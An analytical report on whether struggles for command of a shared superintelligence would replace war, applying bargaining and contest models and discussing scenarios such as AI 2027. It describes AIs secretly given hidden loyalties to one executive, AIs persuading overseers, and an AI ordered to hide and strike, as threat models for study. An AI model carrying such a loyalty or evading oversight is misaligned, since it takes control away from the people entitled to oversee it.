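# Struggles for command of a shared superintelligence, and whether they would replace war

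## What it would mean to fight over a shared superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of thinking, including physics, persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built one. Most of the writing on its dangers is about whether it would obey anyone at all. A smaller body of work is about the case where it does obey, and several people or governments have a right to command it. Whoever pushed the others aside would gain most of what a war could win, and might do it without an army. Rivals might then compete through appointments, court rulings, purges and secret tampering instead of going to war. The open questions are whether they would, and whether fewer people would die if they did.

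No struggle of this kind has happened, so any answer has to rely on formal models, the history of coups, purges and palace guards, and what researchers know about present AI systems and the companies that build them. There is plenty of history, but it concerns rulers who depended on human soldiers and clerks. The evidence about AI comes from systems much less capable than a superintelligence.

### One servant, several commanders

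A shared servant is a superintelligence that obeys orders and has more than one rightful commander. Its commanders are co-principals, and the group in which they make decisions is the council. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the council is a committee of ten to twenty company executives and government officials. The system in the forecast is almost a million AI researchers working around the clock at forty times human speed.

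Instead of sharing one superintelligence, rival groups could each command their own. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A world with many rival superintelligences would look more like today's world of rival states, and its conflicts might look more like today's.

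Obedience means that the servant carries out its commanders' orders as they intend them and has no competing aims of its own. Kastner (2025) also makes this large assumption in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story for the AI Futures Project about an executive who secretly makes his company's AIs loyal to himself, and admits that it may very well be false. Kastner adds that, from the outside, an executive taking power with a loyal AI looks the same as an AI that is using the executive and will turn on him later. The project's team estimates a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator by means of AI, provided that AI does not take over by itself, and a higher chance if small groups count too, but it calls these figures guesses.

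From here on, this report assumes that the superintelligence obeys commands. If it obeyed nobody, the co-principals might still fight over it, but none of them could win.

Even an obedient servant needs a recognition rule, a way of telling whose orders are valid. Developers today put something like this, often vaguely, into a specification, the document that sets out how an AI should behave and whom it should obey. A faction is a group of co-principals, or of people around them, who act together to gain command. It can try to change the recognition rule openly, by votes or decrees, or bypass it by giving the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve everyone it should. A faction that gains sole or dominant command by either route has captured the servant.

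### What a faction of the nine would gain

Suppose a council of nine members commands a superintelligence by majority vote, so that any five can give it an order, and whoever commands it divides the value of its work equally. If all nine share, each gets about 11%. If five members always vote together and keep everything, each gets 20%. A single commander gets 100%. Going from nine members to five multiplies each remaining member's share by 1.8, while going from five to one multiplies it by five, so most of the gain comes in the later rounds, after the first four members have been excluded.

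The sum is crude, because how hard the nine would fight depends a good deal on what they want. A cure for a disease works as well for nine people as for one, so a member who mainly wants cures, wealth and a long life gives up little by sharing. But two people who disagree cannot both have the final say over police, weapons and future membership, so a member who mainly wants that control has more reason to fight.

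A majority is also unstable. There are 126 ways to pick five members out of nine, and each member belongs to 70 of them. The four on the losing side need to win over only one of the five to form a majority. A faction that rules through votes alone therefore holds command only until its least contented member gets a better offer. Capture removes that danger. If the five use their majority to strike the other four from the recognition rule, the servant stops answering those four, and a later bargain with them gains nothing. The same reasoning then applies to the remaining council of five, in which three votes are enough.

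No human ruler governs alone. A dictator needs soldiers and police to carry out orders, and they sometimes refuse. Someone with sole command of a superintelligence that ran the drones and the ministries would need far fewer such people.

### War, coup, purge and the rest

Researchers use death counts to decide which conflicts are wars. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program records a state-based armed conflict once fighting that involves at least one government kills 25 people in a calendar year, and calls it a war at 1,000. For a war between states, the Correlates of War project requires 1,000 combatants to die in combat within twelve months, while Uppsala also counts civilians killed in the fighting. The Falklands War of 1982, with about 900 dead, was close to the 1,000-death threshold.

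Neither threshold counts people whom a government executes away from a battlefield. Soviet police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and none of them count as war deaths under these definitions. Anyone comparing struggles for command with wars has to count such killings separately, or the struggles will look safer than they are.

The other terms describe ways of taking or keeping power inside a state or a ruling body:

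- A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to unseat its ruler. Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973.
- In a self-coup the ruler illegally takes more power. President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress in April 1992 with the army's support.
- A purge is the removal of members of a ruling group by others in it, through dismissal, exile, prison or death. Stalin had most of the Central Committee that the Communist Party elected in 1934 shot within a few years.
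- Packing means changing a body's membership so that one side controls its decisions. President Carlos Menem of Argentina got a friendly Supreme Court in 1990 by enlarging it from five judges to nine.
- Praetorian describes guards or operators who protect a ruler and use that position to choose or remove rulers. Rome's Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax in AD 193 and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

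### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who calls a struggle for command of a shared superintelligence "a new form of war" may mean that it has the stakes of a war, that it replaces war, or that it is as violent as a war. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

A struggle for command can have enormous stakes without replacing a war. After Stalin died in March 1953, his heirs competed for command of a nuclear-armed superpower. By the end of the year they had shot Lavrenty Beria, the former police chief, and six of his associates, but the leaders who lost out later mostly lost only their jobs. Their struggle did not replace a war, because Malenkov and Khrushchev were never going to raise armies against each other.

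The claim about stakes depends mostly on how much the technology would let one person do with sole command. The claim about replacement is harder to support, because it requires a war that would otherwise have happened. Whether there would have been one depends on who sits on the council. If the nine members are heads of government with their own armies, a fight inside the council may replace a war between their countries. It may also start one, if an expelled member goes home and mobilises. The Roman auction of 193, for example, set off four years of civil war. If the nine are executives of one company, there was no war to replace, and any violence they commit is additional. Testing the claim about violence means counting the dead, including those executed.

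A bloodless contest would not be war as Carl von Clausewitz defined it. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer defined war as an act of force to compel an enemy to do one's will, and called it the continuation of policy by other means. On that view, the aims come from policy, and the use of force makes it war. A faction that gets its way by a vote, however much it wins, has carried on policy by ordinary means.

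In lectures in Paris in 1976, Michel Foucault reversed the saying and described politics as the continuation of war by other means. On this view, a peaceful order preserves the balance of strength left by the last war. That fits the council rather well, since some of the nine probably have seats because they could have made trouble without one. But if all politics is war, then every budget vote is an act of war, and it makes no sense to ask whether politics would replace war.

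Clausewitz remarked that a conqueror is always a lover of peace and would gladly march in unopposed. He also compared battle to cash payment in commerce, which may be rare but underpins every deal on credit. By that standard, a bloodless capture is warlike to the extent that the losers give way because they expect force if they refuse. Four members who leave the chamber because the superintelligence controls the doors and the drones have yielded to force, even if nobody touches them. They would not be yielding to force if they accepted a court ruling that they could have defied. It still seems better to keep the word "war" for organised fighting that kills people, and to call the rest a struggle. Otherwise, whether struggles would replace war becomes a matter of definition rather than evidence.

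### The founders of OpenAI and the fear of a dictatorship

Concern about such a fight predates the technology. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) lists among its design aims that an AI's starting rules should give living people no motive to fight over them. In 2017, OpenAI's founders fought on a smaller scale, over control of a laboratory with about 55 employees.

In September 2017, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were negotiating over a for-profit company to build artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In emails that OpenAI (2024) later published, Musk proposed a board of about twelve, or about sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Musk would appoint four directors, the other three founders would have three seats, and new investors and independents would fill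 the rest. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. On a board of sixteen, he would control a quarter of the votes. Adding or removing a director would require all but one of the existing directors to agree.

Together, those rules make the change look less certain. If all but one must agree, any two directors can block a new member. Once Musk had filled his four seats, his appointees could have stopped the board from growing, but his plan relied on that growth to dilute his control. Musk did not expect this to happen. In his experience, a single board vote almost never decided a real battle, and he wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board truly opposed the founders.

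On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote back that they had nearly committed themselves and had realised it was a mistake. They objected that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", when OpenAI existed in part to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they expected him to keep control once the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary". Being free to quit did not reassure them, because a company on its way to AGI would matter more than any one person who left.

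Scholars of war would call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able to break it and cannot prove now that it will not. The two men were also suspicious of Altman, and in the same email they asked him why the title of chief executive was so important to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He resigned as co-chair the following February.

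The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it as a document from the case. OpenAI also published it in December 2024 to show its side of the story, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* pointed out, so the selection of material around it is not neutral. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The four people involved used board seats, shares, titles, money and the threat to leave in their dispute. The exchange is weak evidence about superintelligence, since none of them had anything like one, but it shows that people who took the prospect seriously could not agree on a board because of what one of them might do with a superintelligence years later.

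Few people have worked through such a struggle in detail. In Kastner's scenario, the government sets up a committee that votes on the company's decisions, and a few of its members consider grabbing more power. But by then the AIs secretly serve the chief executive, and they talk the members out of it before a struggle begins. In a comment on the scenario on the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader asked for another in which a small group like that committee holds command and a power struggle breaks out within it. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario that came out of work with the same team, instead follows a four-way race between AI projects. If anyone has since written the committee version, it has not become widely known.

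## Why rivals might fight over command instead of territory

Wars do great harm to both sides, and leaders usually know this before they start one. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two governments that can foresee this harm do not agree on the likely result and avoid the fighting. Very little of his answer is specific to land, so it applies to any prize that two parties both want, including command of a shared superintelligence.

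In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if side A would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. This range widens as the costs of fighting rise.

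Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble with its survival and that the prize can be divided into small shares. He allows that Hitler may have been an exception to the first assumption.

He also thought that territory was probably the main thing states fight over, and noted that it can add to their military strength. A superintelligence that designed weapons and ran armies would add far more strength than any province, and co-principals would already have a lawful way to reach it. If command gave them most of what they could gain by conquest, they would have less reason to fight over land and more reason to struggle with each other for command. But they would also have good reason to settle, so any theory of such struggles must include an explanation of why they might fail to.

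### Why the nine might fail to strike a bargain

A bargain can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If both people in the example were certain of victory, each would value a fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy them both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one side must know something it has a reason to hide. Before the war of 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances against Russia at fifty-fifty, while Russia's leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but it could not reveal the plan to win concessions because the plan might then no longer work.

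A council member who had found a secret way to change the servant's recognition rule would be in Japan's position. The discovery would give the member a lot of leverage in a negotiation, but the other eight would block the method as soon as they heard of it. Votes are easier to bargain over because everyone can count them. So hidden information gives more reason to expect covert capture than an open battle in the chamber.

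Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same theory to a war between AIs and people. He expects the two sides to disagree about their odds of winning, because AI abilities are hard to measure and the weapons would be new. Human factions that hoped to turn a shared superintelligence on each other would have similar trouble judging their chances. Unlike past warring governments, though, they could all ask the same superintelligence who would win, which would help only as long as they all trusted its answer.

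However, better information does not always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims and went to war once it was surer. Many civil wars also go on for years after each side has learned how strong the other is. If eight members discovered that the ninth really did want sole command, they would be less inclined to share with him.

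Sole command also looks impossible to divide. Fearon's example is the throne of Spain, over which France and Prussia went to war in 1870. In principle the two candidates could have taken turns, though probably nobody thought of suggesting it. He adds that Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid a war. Powell shows that a lottery is always better than a fight with the same odds. If two sides are evenly matched and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, a fight is worth 40% of the prize to each side, while a coin toss is worth 50%.

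The nine could likewise draw lots for sole command, which would give each of them the same 11% on average as sharing. But the eight losers would have to let the winner take control of a machine that could help him break every promise to them. Powell compares the difficulty to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. On his account, the difficulty with an indivisible prize is therefore a commitment problem.

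Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows a commitment problem in its purest form. Each prefers peace to the risk of a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. The servant could act as a sheriff for the nine by enforcing any deal they made. But they are fighting over command of the servant, so the deal would last only until somebody changed whom it obeys.

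Concessions can cause the same trouble when they make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. Building on a later model of Fearon's, Powell finds that gradual concessions need not lead to war, but a sudden jump in one side's strength can. If fighting would destroy a fraction d of the prize, a jump of at least d/(1 − d) in one side's chance of victory guarantees a fight between patient rivals. For d = 0.2, that is 25 percentage points.

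One more seat on a council can add a little power or a great deal, depending on whether it creates a majority. On a council of nine, a faction that goes from two votes to three gains a little influence, but one that goes from four to five can order anything a majority can. Members might trade favours for years and then fight bitterly over a single vacancy that would decide the majority.

### What the rivals would spend

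Rivals who never use violence still spend money, favours and time on winning. Economists study this with contest models, in which each rival's chance of winning depends on how much every rival has spent. In the simplest version described in *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007), a rival who does a third of the spending has a one-third chance of winning.

Suppose the prize is worth V, one rival spends x, and everyone together spends S. The rival expects to win V·x/S and pays x whatever happens. One more unit of spending raises the expected winnings by V(S − x)/S², so the rival stops when that equals 1. If there are n equal rivals, S is n times x, and each of them spends

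x = V(n − 1)/n².

If two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 25, for a total of 50. Five rivals spend 16 each, for a total of 80. Nine rivals spend about 9.9 each, for a total of 89, and each expects to keep only 1.2 after subtracting what it spent. If the nine had shared the prize equally without a contest, each would have received about 11.

The rivals also cannot easily agree to spend less. If both promise to spend only 5, each expects to keep 45. But if one spends 5 as promised and the other secretly spends 17, the cheater wins 77% of the time and keeps 60 on average. In a council, the spending would include lawyers, bodyguards and gifts, and perhaps much of the superintelligence's working time, as members set it to watch each other.

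How much rivals spend depends on the rules of the contest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss a number that measures how strongly extra spending affects the odds of winning. Doubling it from 1 to 2 raises two rivals' total spending from 50 to 100, the full value of the prize. If the rules instead favour one side so much that it would win four times in five with equal spending, each side spends 16 and the total falls from 50 to 32. Nine equal rivals under rules that reward the slightest advantage would be in about the most wasteful contest possible. Joining factions would help. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that groups tend to reduce total spending, even when the winners still have to fight over how to share the prize.

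Actual spending seems to be lower than this. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, report that Gordon Tullock, the economist who began this research, was struck by how little people spend on lobbying compared with what they stand to win. One of his explanations was that voters and the press force democratic politicians to hand out privileges indirectly. Another was that most lobbying comes from groups whose members all share the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Hillman and Long note that autocracies lack these restraints, and that a petitioner there has fewer people to win over. Unless the nine answered to voters, their council would be more like an autocracy, so low spending on lobbying in Washington or Brussels is weak evidence that the nine would also spend little.

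Ambitious people also tend to overrate their chances. According to *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), overconfidence draws in more contestants and can push total spending above the value of the prize. But extreme overconfidence among only a few rivals lowers their effort.

### Votes or force

How the winner holds the prize partly determines whether rivals spend on lawyers or soldiers. Hillman and Long argue that rivals lobby for a monopoly if a government assigns it, and go to war for it if the owner keeps it by physically keeping competitors out. A superintelligence that obeyed whoever the council lawfully appointed would likewise attract lobbying and lawsuits, but rivals would want troops if it obeyed whoever held the building and the passwords.

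The choice between force and procedure also depends on how much of the prize force would destroy. Suppose a faction would have a 0.6 chance of winning by force, but force would destroy half the prize. Through votes and courts, it would have a 0.4 chance of winning and destroy nothing. Force is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the prize and procedure is worth 0.4, so the faction chooses procedure even though it is more likely to lose. With these odds, it would prefer force if the damage were less than a third of the prize, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

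A shared servant would presumably run in large data centres that depended on power stations and chip factories. Missiles could wreck all of these, which gives rivals a reason to struggle within the committee instead of going to war. But a small armed group that seized the control room would damage almost nothing. The model also includes only damage to the prize. Shooting four colleagues at a meeting would leave the servant intact, so concern for the prize would not protect them.

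When force destroys only a fifth of what is at stake, the other side has reason to make an offer. It would expect 0.6 if everyone kept to procedure, but only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in a fight. If it offers the first faction 0.55 and keeps 0.45, both do better than by fighting. Skaperdas (2006) makes the general point in *Bargaining Versus Fighting* that arming and going to court leave the two sides with different fallback positions, and so lead to different settlements. Here the first faction gets more than 0.4 without using force, because it could have used it. This would look like peaceful politics to an observer, although the threat of violence had set the terms.

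### Striking before the odds get worse

So far the rivals have had one decision to make. The danger grows when their strength is changing and a rival that loses command can never regain it.

Suppose the servant's work is worth 1 today and 9 over all the years to come, for a total of 10. Two evenly matched rivals share command. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything, which is worth 5, but loses 0.5 in the fighting, so each can expect 4.5. One of them expects her chances to fall to one in five by next year, perhaps because the other's allies are about to take over the servant's operations. If she waits, she can get at most all of today's value, which is 1. After that, her rival has no reason to leave her more than she could expect to win by fighting, which is at most a fifth of 9, or 1.8. Waiting therefore brings her at most 2.8, so she fights now for the expected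 4.5.

Both rivals would have done better to split everything evenly forever, since each would have had 5 instead of 4.5. The rival who is gaining strength would gladly promise that today, but next year he would have no reason to keep his word. They fight even though neither is mistaken about the other or enjoys fighting. Fearon stresses that the weakening side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack.

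With the same costs, a much smaller loss of power would be enough to make a rival strike. She would do so if she expected her chances of winning to fall from 50% to anything below 39%. If she expected them to fall to 20%, she would strike whenever the future was worth more than about 3.3 times as much as today. Someone who took sole command of a superintelligence might keep it for life, or longer if it could extend their life, which would make the future worth far more than today.

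A long future together can make rivals more likely to fight when a single victory settles that future. People often assume that it encourages cooperation, because those who cheat today will be punished later. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) built a model in which open conflict becomes more likely as the future matters more, and then confirmed the prediction in a laboratory experiment. The experiment supports the logic, but its stakes were nothing like command of a superintelligence, so it cannot show how heads of government would behave.

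Powell finds that a bargain breaks down when one side's strength grows in a single step by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, they would save 1 between them, while the rival's position improves by more than 2. The same condition explains fighting in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars, so the theory applies whether a side uses an army or a change in the rules.

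The speed of the shift matters. If her chances fell from 50% to 20% in ten small yearly steps, no single step would be large enough to make fighting worthwhile. A superintelligence that could redesign weapons or rewrite its own controls within weeks would leave little room for such gradual change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the rapid progress that advanced AI might bring, lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among its main risks and argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. In the example, the rivals would have to make the deal before either side expects to weaken.

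### Fear of a colleague's coup

A member may also strike for fear that another will strike first. Suppose whichever of two rivals moves first wins 80% of the time, and the fight destroys a fifth of the prize. Striking first is then worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 64% of the prize. Each rival would need at least 64% to refrain from striking, and no division can give both that much. If the fight destroyed half the prize, each would need only 40%, so an even split would be enough for both. When the first to move is certain to win, no division is safe unless fighting destroys at least half the prize.

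Changing the recognition rule could come close to that last case, because it would shut the others out at once and break very little.

With nine members, trying to seize sole command becomes tempting at a lower chance of success, because each member has less to lose. If a failed attempt means losing only the seat, a member with an 11% share gains on average from any attempt with a better than one-in-nine chance of success. Harsh punishment raises that threshold. If failure means death, and he counts death as a loss equal to the whole prize, he needs a 56% chance.

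Fear lowers it again. If he believes there is a 30% chance that a colleague will seize command this year, his 11% share is worth only about 8% to him, and a riskier attempt of his own starts to look sensible. If his colleagues notice his preparations, their shares are worth less to them as well. He could ask for better safeguards for everyone, or put people loyal to him in charge of the servant's operators. The second might protect him better against that colleague, but to the other seven it would look just like preparation for a coup.

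Fearon thinks the advantage of striking first seldom makes peace impossible by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about that advantage, it became a concern only late in the crisis, and they had been living at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other quarrels more dangerous. This is less reassuring for a new council, which would not have years of peaceful experience with a superintelligence. But most people are more cautious than these calculations assume, and a member who is already rich and safe might not risk his life for sole command even at good odds.

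### Why wars between states could continue

A council that commands a superintelligence can replace war only among its own members. Suppose two governments share command and a third is left out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought it calls the dominance doctrine, which holds that AI will take over the research that improves AI, so that even a small lead will keep growing, and the leader will eventually be able to disable everyone else's defences easily. If the third government believes this, it will see itself as the weakening rival, whose chances in a war are about to fall almost to zero.

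In the earlier example, where everything is worth 10 and an attacker loses 0.5 by fighting, such an outsider gains by attacking at once if it has more than a 15% chance of winning. A war between nuclear powers would mean far greater losses. If fighting meant losses of 4, the outsider would need better than even odds, and at 9 it would never attack. So the danger depends a good deal on whether the outsider can find a way to attack without losing much.

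*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation has. Critics have asked how an outsider would know when a project had come close enough, and how long sabotage would set it back. A government that doubted it could recognise the moment would be tempted to attack early. If it thought sabotage would delay a rival by only a few months, it might prefer something more destructive.

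The threat would also have to last for years, and Powell argues that this can cause wars too, because a state may decide that one war costs less than guarding against an enemy forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He did not start that war, and the deterrence lasted for decades.

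Some American writers hope to settle with outsiders from a position of strength. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win the race. China would accept limits on its own AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. But by then nothing would hold the United States to its side of the deal, and China's leaders could work that out beforehand.

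A transfer of real power would be more convincing. Fearon describes an old European diplomatic practice in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. Giving the outsider a council seat and a vote that the others could not easily take away would serve the same purpose, but the outsider would then bring its quarrels into the council.

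This all assumes that superintelligence would be decisive. Amadori and colleagues also describe a replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over a large share of human work without upsetting the military balance. If they are right, a government with no seat loses money and influence but can still defend itself, so it has much less reason to strike.

Several governments might instead each command their own obedient superintelligence. In the worst case, one owner tells his AI to hide, improve itself and strike when it is sure to win. Any owner could give this order, so each new owner adds to the risk. Only the first to do it succeeds, so each has a reason to hurry, and the others would have no later chance to punish him.

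If a first strike were so easy, the earliest owner of a superintelligence could probably have stopped the others from building theirs. If it were too hard for the earliest owner, later owners might fail as well. Attack also has a clearer advantage in some fields, such as biological weapons, than in others. And each government would have a superhuman adviser able to warn it that a race to strike would ruin everyone. Nine states have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war, which suggests that a small number of owners could coexist without war for some time, but this is weaker evidence about whether twenty or fifty could.

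### When a struggle would replace a war, and when it would start one

These models show which circumstances make fighting more likely, but they cannot predict a particular fight. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a given war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. Fearon concedes that states always keep secrets and never have a higher authority to police them, and that neither fact can explain why only some disputes end in war.

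A struggle inside the council seems most likely to replace a war when every government that might otherwise have fought has a seat and expects to do better there than by attacking. It also helps if a war would wreck the superintelligence, and if the balance of influence shifts slowly enough for governments to renegotiate as it changes. Two hostile powers that shared one superintelligence in a few vulnerable data centres might fit this description. They would spy on each other and quarrel over appointments, but neither would want to bomb the data centres.

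Friendly governments, such as those of Denmark and Norway, have no war for a struggle over command to replace, and neither do the executives of one company. Command of a shared superintelligence would be a new prize for them, and the contest model suggests that they could waste much of its value by competing for it.

A struggle can also start a war, even if its members are not reckless. In Powell's model, a country would be better off at peace, but the faction in power prefers to fight because victory would help keep it in office. Suppose the country holds 70% of what it disputes with its neighbour. It has a 70% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 10% of the total. War is then worth 63% of the total to the country, less than the 70% it already has. The ruling faction gets 90% of the country's share if it stays in power and 10% if it loses power. In peacetime it has a 50% chance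 of staying in power, so it expects 35% of the total. Victory would raise that chance to 90%, which makes war worth almost 52% to the faction. Even if the neighbour gave up everything, the faction could expect only 50% from peace.

A council member at risk of losing his seat could reason in the same way if a crisis abroad would persuade his colleagues to keep him. If they expelled him and he still had an army at home, he would also have the weakening rival's motive, because he could expect his position to worsen every month that the others controlled the superintelligence without him.

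Outsiders might also react to the struggle. A council of nine quarrelling members may never agree to attack anyone, so a neighbour can live with it for years. If one member is about to gain sole command, the neighbour has to consider how that person would use it, and may strike before the takeover is complete. Anyone planning to take command would therefore want to hide the plan from foreign governments as well as from the council. Amadori and colleagues observe that it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could stay stable at home. Its neighbours could have reason to fear the instability, and perhaps more reason to fear that one person would end it by taking command.

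## Whose orders the servant obeys and how command can be captured

The recognition rule, which determines whose orders the servant obeys, largely decides where factions struggle for command, because they have to satisfy it, change it or get round it. The servant might obey named people, the holders of certain offices, the vote of a council, the law, or its own judgement of who is entitled to command. Each choice makes different people worth bribing, threatening or replacing.

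### Named people and office-holders

Suppose the servant recognises nine people by face, voice and a secret key. No one else can be appointed, so a rival has to control one of the nine or impersonate one. Fraudsters used impersonation in 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief and fake colleagues. A superintelligence would probably spot a fake. Coercion is harder to deal with, because the order really does come from one of the nine. They could tell the servant to ignore orders given under duress, but then anyone who disliked an order would claim it was given under duress.

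A fixed list also gives rivals a reason to kill. Suppose a faction holds four of the nine votes. If a dead member's vote lapses, killing two of the other five members gives the faction a majority of four out of seven. If an order always needs five votes, those two murders gain the faction nothing, but any five deaths would leave too few members to command the servant.

A servant that obeys office-holders removes much of that motive, because command passes to a successor. Rivals then compete over elections, appointments and dismissals, and sometimes over who holds the office at all. The Bank of England faced a dispute of this last kind over about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold. Nicolás Maduro and Juan Guaidó both claimed to be Venezuela's president, and each appointed a central-bank board that gave the Bank conflicting instructions. Maduro controlled the army and the ministries, but the British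 government recognised Guaidó, and in December 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts had to accept that choice. A servant that obeys office-holders would also need someone to settle disputed successions, and rivals would target whoever did so.

People close to an office-holder can also use the office in his name. After President Woodrow Wilson's stroke in October 1919, his wife and his doctor controlled who saw him and which papers reached him, and they kept most of the government from knowing how ill he was.

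The office-holder himself may be the greater danger. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a chief executive whom the AIs must obey because of his post. He orders them to make the next generation of AIs loyal to him personally. They think this would probably be legal, and compare it to a boss changing the hiring process to favour loyalists, except that the AIs could be more loyal than any human recruit. Dismissing him afterwards would not end his control, because the new AIs would obey him whether or not he held the post.

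### The committee in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the company's specification for its AIs is vague at first, but it seems to put the company's leaders at the top of the chain of command. Some of the people around the project fantasise about taking over the world. The executives justify this by saying that the President will make the AIs loyal to him if they wait, and the President by saying that an unelected chief executive already controls them. Both fear that the other will strike first, but neither moves. Would-be plotters worry that their allies would lose their nerve or that the AIs would betray them. Engineers can also read the AIs' reasoning at this stage, which makes a hidden loyalty easier to find.

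An Oversight Committee then takes over, with five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It works under four rules:

- An order that the committee formally approves outranks an order from any single project leader, which in turn outranks orders from anyone else on the project.
- Every member has to approve a change to the specification.
- The AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
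- All members, with their staff and AI assistants, can read the logs of everybody's dealings with the AIs, apart from those of ordinary consumers.

Requiring every signature makes an open capture much harder. Suppose a faction on the council of nine has a 50% chance of winning over each member, independently of the others. It has a 50% chance of getting at least five votes, but only a 1 in 512 chance of getting all nine. But requiring unanimity also lets one stubborn or corrupt member block a change that everyone else thinks urgent. In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could break up a session of parliament, and neighbouring powers paid deputies to do it.

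The requirement protects the text of the specification better than it protects the committee's membership. A faction that cannot get the last signature has a reason to pack the committee or purge the person who refuses to sign. The officials in the scenario work for the President, who could presumably replace most of them, so up to half the signatures might depend on one man. A faction may not even need to change the specification. If the committee approves ordinary orders by majority, a majority could have the AIs investigate an uncooperative colleague.

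The open logs keep committee members from using a superintelligence to plot against each other. The scenario's 2028 election tests this, because the AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world and the members support different candidates. Nobody can get its advice in secret, so they have to argue about it openly. They settle on equal access for both major parties, partly from idealism and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press. The President and several allies sit on the committee, and few members support his party's opponent, but enough members vote to keep the AI's help roughly even.

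But the logs would only work if somebody could read them. By the spring of 2028, the scenario's AIs do the equivalent of about 110,000 years of human thought every day. Members could read each other's requests, but they would need AI assistants to check what the AIs then did. If the assistants were copies of the same system, members could trust the check only as far as they trusted the system. Members could also still plot on paper, which the logs would not record.

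Kokotajlo and colleagues do not expect such an arrangement to last. They think the public would sooner or later realise how much power the committee had and demand it back, and that the committee would either give way or use the AIs to end democracy. If the members were split, the AIs would not all work for one side, and Congress could have real influence over the outcome. Because the AIs could foresee all this, Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the main power struggle in 2028, within about a year of the committee's creation, even if outsiders saw none of it.

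### Orders that break the law

A council could instead tell the servant to refuse any unlawful order, whoever gives it. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Law-Following AI*. They contrast an AI that refuses to break the law with an "AI henchman", a loyal AI that breaks the law when that would help its employer. They argue that legislators could impose legal duties on AIs without giving them rights. The idea matters most for AIs that do a government's work, because a ruler who wants to break the law today needs officials and soldiers who will go along with it.

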